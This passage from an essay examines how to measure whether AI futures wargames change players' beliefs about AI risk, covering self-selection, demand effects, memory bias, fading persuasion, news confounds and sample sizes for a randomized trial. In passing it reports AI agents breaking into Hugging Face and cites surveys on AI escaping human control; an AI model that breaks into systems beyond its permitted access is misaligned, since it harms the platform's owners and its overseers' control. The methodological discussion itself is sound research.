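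This is a good reply, but it only works if the players belong to the intended audience. Four of the 43 games were for AI companies. The study has no category for governments, so any games for officials must be among the three marked "other" or under another heading, such as training courses. The charity lists government AI policy teams among its clients, but the published study gives little idea of how officials responded. University courses, student groups and other training courses account for 19 games. The charity also wants to educate future decision-makers, so these players belong to the intended audience too, but a change in a student's beliefs would have to last for years to affect a government.

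The reply is also weaker when officials can choose whether to play. Suppose a government has 1,000 officials who work on AI, and the game would shift 300 of them by 15 points and the rest not at all. If 80 percent of volunteers are again movable, the average shift in the first games will be 12 points. But after 375 officials have played, all 300 movable ones will have played, and later games will have no effect. Even if every official eventually plays, the average shift across all 1,000 can't exceed 4.5 points unless the players also persuade their colleagues.

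An organizer who only wants to run a few games for interested officials can reasonably use the 12-point figure, but one who wants to make the game part of every official's training should expect something closer to 4.5 points. Some supporters have the larger goal. The documentary's fundraising page says that "we would all sleep much better" if every government had played a version of the game.

The people organizers most want to reach may be the least like their past players. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that he would like members of the Trump administration to play, to help them realize that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. Axios noted that the administration had so far shown less interest in AI safety. Officials who accepted an invitation would probably be among its more curious members. Their reactions, like those of players at an Effective Altruism conference,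 would be a poor guide to how the game would affect colleagues who declined.

An average may still be the wrong thing to measure when a few people have most of the power. A game that changed the views of only one official in ten could matter a great deal if that official advised the president. But organizers would need evidence that this particular official's views had changed, and a small average shift among officials would not provide it.

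### Whole classes and company teams

Organizers can reduce some of these problems by surveying groups that existed before the game. Intelligence Rising's organizers have had many chances to do this, since 38 of the 43 games were for such groups. If a lecturer makes the game required in a course, the players will include students who would not have volunteered. A company team may also include people who come because their manager booked the session.

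The two games for insurance companies are especially interesting because their players may resemble an official new to AI strategy more than players at an Effective Altruism conference do. Insurers work with risk, but most don't work on AI strategy. With the usual 8 to 12 players per game, though, the two games would provide only 16 to 24 sets of answers.

A class or team also comes with a list of names, so organizers can see who missed the second survey, remind them, and contact the same people months later. They can also create a fair comparison group. In a class of 24, for example, 12 students chosen at random could play this week and the other 12 next week. Everyone would answer the same questions at the start and again just before the second group plays. News about AI would affect both groups, so a difference between their shifts would be better evidence that the game had an effect.

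One class would be too small. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, the difference between two groups of 12 has a standard error of about 8 points, before allowing for players in the same game influencing each other. With seven classes of 24, and the same intraclass correlation of 0.2 among the students who have played, the standard error would fall to about 4.5 points. Researchers could then probably detect an effect of 12 points but not one of 4.5.

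Running the game with existing groups doesn't completely remove self-selection. Students may have picked the course because they already worried about AI, and a company that books a game about AI risk is probably more interested in the subject than its competitors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say whether students or employees had to attend. They also noticed that players with technical backgrounds often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A computer science class and a policy team could therefore learn different things from the same game, so results from one might not apply to the other.

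Players who know each other may also answer less honestly. An employee might not want to tell a manager that the company's product could be dangerous, and a student might give the answer that seems likely to please the lecturer. Anonymous forms with private codes would help, especially if someone other than the manager or lecturer collected them.

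## How far players' own reports can be trusted

Surveying a whole class or company team reduces the bias from who answers, but the answers can still be wrong. Players may misreport their beliefs without lying. Some want to please the organizer or fit in with the group, some misremember what they thought before the game, and others describe a mood that will pass within days.

### Pleasing the organizer

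After four hours of play, most players can guess what the organizers hope they have learned. Players who enjoyed the game and like the facilitator may raise their risk estimate by a few points out of politeness.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) deliberately created such demand effects to find out how large they can be. About 19,000 people took part in their online experiments, which used 11 standard tasks such as sharing money with a stranger. The researchers told some people that they expected participants to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations across the tasks. When the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favor, the average difference grew to 0.6 standard deviations, with a range from 0.23 to 1.06.

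If players' risk estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the hint would shift the average estimate by 2.6 points and the request for a favor would shift it by 12. The average rise at Harvard was 6.4 points, so a demand effect in a game could be small or could explain the whole rise, depending on how strongly players feel that the organizers want a particular answer.

Other researchers have found even weaker effects online. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. On average, this made no detectable difference, even when respondents could earn money by confirming the hypothesis. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports a similar result for 2,254 people.

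But demand effects are more likely in a game than in an online survey. Mummolo and Peterson explain that in laboratories these effects come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give participants in person. A facilitator can give such cues throughout an afternoon of play. Online respondents also struggle to guess an experiment's purpose because they tend to see only one version of it, whereas someone who answers the same question about extinction before and after a game about AI can guess the purpose immediately.

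Some players may even react against the organizers. A senior official who resents being taught, for example, might lower a risk estimate to make a point. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, participants moved toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 toward it to a shift of 0.46 away from it. Because of this variation, organizers can't correct their results by subtracting a standard amount for politeness.

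Organizers could measure the effect of politeness in their own games. Just before the second survey, they would tell a randomly chosen half of the players that they expect people to become more worried, and tell the other half that they expect people to become less worried. If both halves gave similar answers, politeness would probably explain little of the shift. In their review of the evidence, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that this kind of check works well and that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

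### Agreeing with the room

In a debrief, players speak one after another. If the first three say they are alarmed, the fourth may not want to seem like the only one who learned nothing. This pressure comes from the other players, so it remains even if the organizers have no stake in the answer. It can also keep a frightened player quiet among skeptics.

Private forms should help, but it's unclear how much. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth cite two studies in which anonymity affected how generously people behaved in experiments, and another that found little effect. The group's opinion may also still influence players when they fill in a private form, because they have just spent an hour hearing it.

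Organizers could ask players to fill in the form after they leave their roles but before the debrief, and again after it. Any difference would show how far the debrief moved their answers, but not whether they had heard a good argument or just wanted to agree. Another survey a week later, when players are away from the group, would give some idea of which it was.

### Remembering an earlier view

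A player who says "I used to think this was science fiction" is reporting a memory. The British Psychological Society reports that in Wolfe and Williams's experiments, students who changed their beliefs after reading a text that argued against their own position remembered their old beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been. Players who change their minds may therefore be the least able to say what they used to think.

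Asking about the past more carefully doesn't seem to solve this. *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* describes an experiment in which some people recalled their old belief before stating their current one, and their memories were no better. Another group was told their original answers before stating their current belief, and they reported less change, apparently because they wanted to look consistent. Handing back the first form, or letting players scroll up to their old answers in an online survey, could therefore hide a real shift.

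What a player wrote before the game, such as Steven Adler's earlier articles on AI, is a more reliable record of their earlier beliefs than their memory. But even a player with a perfect memory may read the scale differently after playing, an effect called response shift.

### Minutes after the ending

Most surveys and debriefs take place right after the story ends, perhaps with a dice roll that destroyed the world. Research on persuasion suggests that much of what players report then will fade.

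Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, as reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the human persuaders included world champion debaters. Human persuaders moved people's views by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. When 2,782 participants answered again 5 to 10 months later, that effect had fallen to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

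Much of a shift in attitudes can fade within days. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, found that Democrats felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer toward Republicans after talking to a chatbot that played a typical Republican. A week later the difference was 0.05. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, found that learning where political parties stood on an issue influenced people's opinions, and that about half of that influence remained after three days.

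Longer exposure doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a pilot study with 4,423 people whose chatbot was instructed either to defend social media or to give a balanced account whenever the subject came up. The first group's attitudes toward social media were 0.17 standard deviations more favorable while the instructions were active, but only 0.03 nine weeks after the researchers removed them.

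One exception is *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which reports that a reflective conversation with an AI made people more intellectually humble, and that the effect was just as large 14 days later among 400 participants. A debrief in which players examine their own reasoning may be more like this conversation than like a debater's arguments. But two weeks is a short time, and becoming humbler is different from changing a forecast.

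It also matters why an effect fades. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* suggests that people may stop feeling pressure to give the answer researchers want, or may forget the information that persuaded them. If they forgot, they did change their minds for a while, but if the pressure lifted, they may never have changed them. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't easily explain effects that last for months, so a late survey can also help show whether players were only giving the answer they thought researchers wanted.

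If a game raised risk estimates by 6.4 points and the rise faded as much as the human persuaders' effect did, about a third of a point would remain within a year. A four-hour game might well have a more lasting effect than a 14-minute chat, but no organizer seems to have published a follow-up that would settle this.

### The players who write about it

Most players never publish anything about their game, and those who changed their minds have a better story to tell. Suppose 300 people have played a game and 30 of them changed their minds a lot. If three of those 30 and three of the other 270 write about it, half the accounts will describe a large change that only a tenth of the players experienced.

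This problem affects some accounts less than others. Zvi Mowshowitz writes about AI for a living, so he would probably have described his game whether or not it changed his views. We can be less sure of that with someone who writes a single post about a game. Organizers add a further selection when they choose which remarks to publish, as with those from the animal advocates in Warsaw.

Organizers could get a fairer picture by picking a few games at random, asking every player in them for a paragraph a month later, and publishing all the replies.

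### News between two surveys

A survey several months after a game avoids the mood players are in when the game ends, but it leaves more time for the news to change their minds. In 2026, AI news changed quickly enough to complicate even a survey that was open for 11 weeks.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees. The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 63 percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032. One in four saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050.

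The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarizes the launch event, where Tkeshelashvili stressed how much this timing mattered. The survey opened right after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a powerful model, and started Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and the survey closed just before OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people who answered in May may have been reacting to different events than those who answered in July.

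Each person answered only once, so nobody can tell how much the news affected the answers. Suppose a group of officials played an AI futures game in April and answered a follow-up survey in August. If their average estimate of the risk of losing control of AI rose from 20 to 32 percent, the organizers might credit the game with all 12 points. But if the average among similar officials who had not played rose from 20 to 29 percent over the same months, the game would account for only 3 points.

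Subtracting the other group's rise removes the effect of the news only if the news affects both groups equally. Players might pay more attention to a story about escaping AI agents because they had just played through one. In that case the 3 points would include a delayed effect of the game, which organizers could reasonably count as part of its influence.

### A better test

One experiment could deal with most of these problems. Organizers would recruit people who want to play and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would play now, and the second would play several months later. The third would spend the same afternoon as the first on a lecture and reading about the same path to AGI, rivalries and ways a treaty can fail.

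Comparing players with people still waiting to play would show whether the game changes beliefs at all, and comparing them with people who attended the lecture would show whether playing has any effect beyond that of the content. Lira Luttges and colleagues used similar reasoning in one of their experiments, where some Democrats talked to the Republican chatbot, some debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, and some played Space Invaders. On a 100-point scale, the first group gave Republicans an average rating of 29.2, while the other two groups averaged 17.0 and 17.1, so neither chatting with an AI nor having fun could explain the difference.

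An early result could exaggerate the game's advantage over the lecture. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compares two ways to correct false beliefs, a conversation with an AI tutor and a textbook passage. The tutor was more effective at first, but its lead had shrunk two months later because the textbook's effect faded less. The game's advantage could likewise disappear within months, so the evaluators should survey everyone before the event, straight afterwards, a week later and several months later.

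People waiting to play have to answer every survey too. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), training seemed to have a lasting effect on how well Americans told true claims from false ones, but the researchers traced this to people seeing the same claims again. Answering a question about AGI four times could change someone's answer even if they never played. The waiting group also can't play until after the last survey, and over several months some of its members will lose interest or hear about the game from colleagues.

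An outside evaluator should write the questions, collect the forms and publish a plan for the analysis before the first game. The evaluator would also need to check the forms for errors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a given AI milestone. Seventeen of the 111 gave years out of order, and another two gave them in reverse order. Tired players could easily make more mistakes, so an electronic form should flag them while the player can still correct them.

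The evaluator should also record what people do. Lira Luttges and colleagues made participants choose between three minutes of conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death. Of those who had talked to a political chatbot, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had talked about cats and dogs. Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, but had no detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

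After an AI futures game, an evaluator could count how many officials request a briefing on loss of control, or how many students sign up for a course on AI governance. Attendance records don't depend on players' memories, and few people would take a whole course just to be polite. But behavior can also be ambiguous, because a player who now thinks catastrophe is unavoidable may see no point in a briefing.

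### How many players a test would need

Researchers usually want enough people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists. For a comparison of two equal groups, a common approximation is

people per group = 16 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from combining the 80 percent chance with the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. To detect a difference of 5 points when answers have a standard deviation of 20, each group needs 16 × 400 / 25, or 256 people.

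Using answers from before the game reduces the number of people needed. If the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the first answers account for 64 percent (0.8²) of the variance in the second. Only 36 percent of the 256 people are then needed, or about 92.

The required sample size goes back up because players in the same game influence each other, while people waiting at home do not. With 12 players per game and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 3.2 for players and 1 for the waiting group, which multiplies the required sample size by about 2.1. The study also needs more participants because some will miss the last survey. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 69 percent of participants answered the follow-up.

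The standard deviation could also be larger than 20. Lira Luttges and colleagues found values between about 18 and 22 for warmth toward the other party, but people disagree so much about AI catastrophe that 30 may be more realistic. The table gives the number of people in each group for standard deviations of 20 and 30.

| What the calculation includes | Standard deviation of 20 | Standard deviation of 30 |
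|---|---|---|
| Answers after the game only | 256 | 576 |
| Answers from before the game as well | 92 | 207 |
| Players influencing each other | 194 | 436 |
| People missing the last survey | 280 | 630 |

Each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it. With 12 players per game, a trial of 280 players would need about 24 games, and one of 630 would need about 53. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 games in nearly four years, so the smaller trial would take them about two years at that pace. By Girven's 2025 count, RAND had run 52 Day After exercises.

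A lasting effect would be harder to detect. If half of a 5-point shift faded before the last survey, the evaluators would need four times as many people to detect the remaining 2.5 points. The comparison with the lecture would probably need more people too, because the lecture should have some effect of its own. To get enough people, organizers might have to pool their games and agree to ask the same questions.

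A much smaller trial could still detect a 10-point effect. It would need a quarter as many people, or about 70 per group if the standard deviation is 20. Six games would be enough to test whether the average player changes as much as the more dramatic accounts suggest.

### Experiments inside a wargame

Organizers who doubt that busy experts would accept random assignment have a precedent in a wargame run by researchers at Stanford University. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams, each of which advised the US president on a crisis with China near Taiwan. The researchers mainly wanted to compare the experts' decisions with those of language models, but they also varied the scenario at random to see what affected the decisions.

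Some teams learned that a new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate, and others that it was not. The crew's level of training also varied. In the second half, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, whatever the team had recommended. China then either tried to escalate the crisis or to keep things as they were. Lamparth and colleagues found that China's behavior affected which actions the teams chose, but they found no effect of the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

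Accuracy and training may still matter. If the 48 teams were split evenly, with about 24 on each side of a comparison, a difference of less than about 28 percentage points would not be statistically significant for an action that half the teams chose. The experts also chose these actions while playing roles. They filled in surveys before and after the game, but the questions covered matters such as age, education and expertise, so the results can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

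Organizers of AI futures games could use the same method to answer questions that a comparison with a waiting group can't. For example, they could randomly give some groups a fast path to AGI and others a slow one, then ask all players when they expect AGI in reality. If players of the fast version gave earlier dates, the pace the designers chose would have influenced their expectations.

Such experiments have a drawback, however. Lamparth and colleagues kept their games comparable by starting the second half the same way for everyone, whatever players had decided in the first. Players of an AI futures game see their decisions change the world from one turn to the next, which may be a large part of what makes the game persuasive. Evaluators could keep this feature by randomizing only the starting conditions, but the games would then develop differently, and evaluators would need more games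 to see a pattern.
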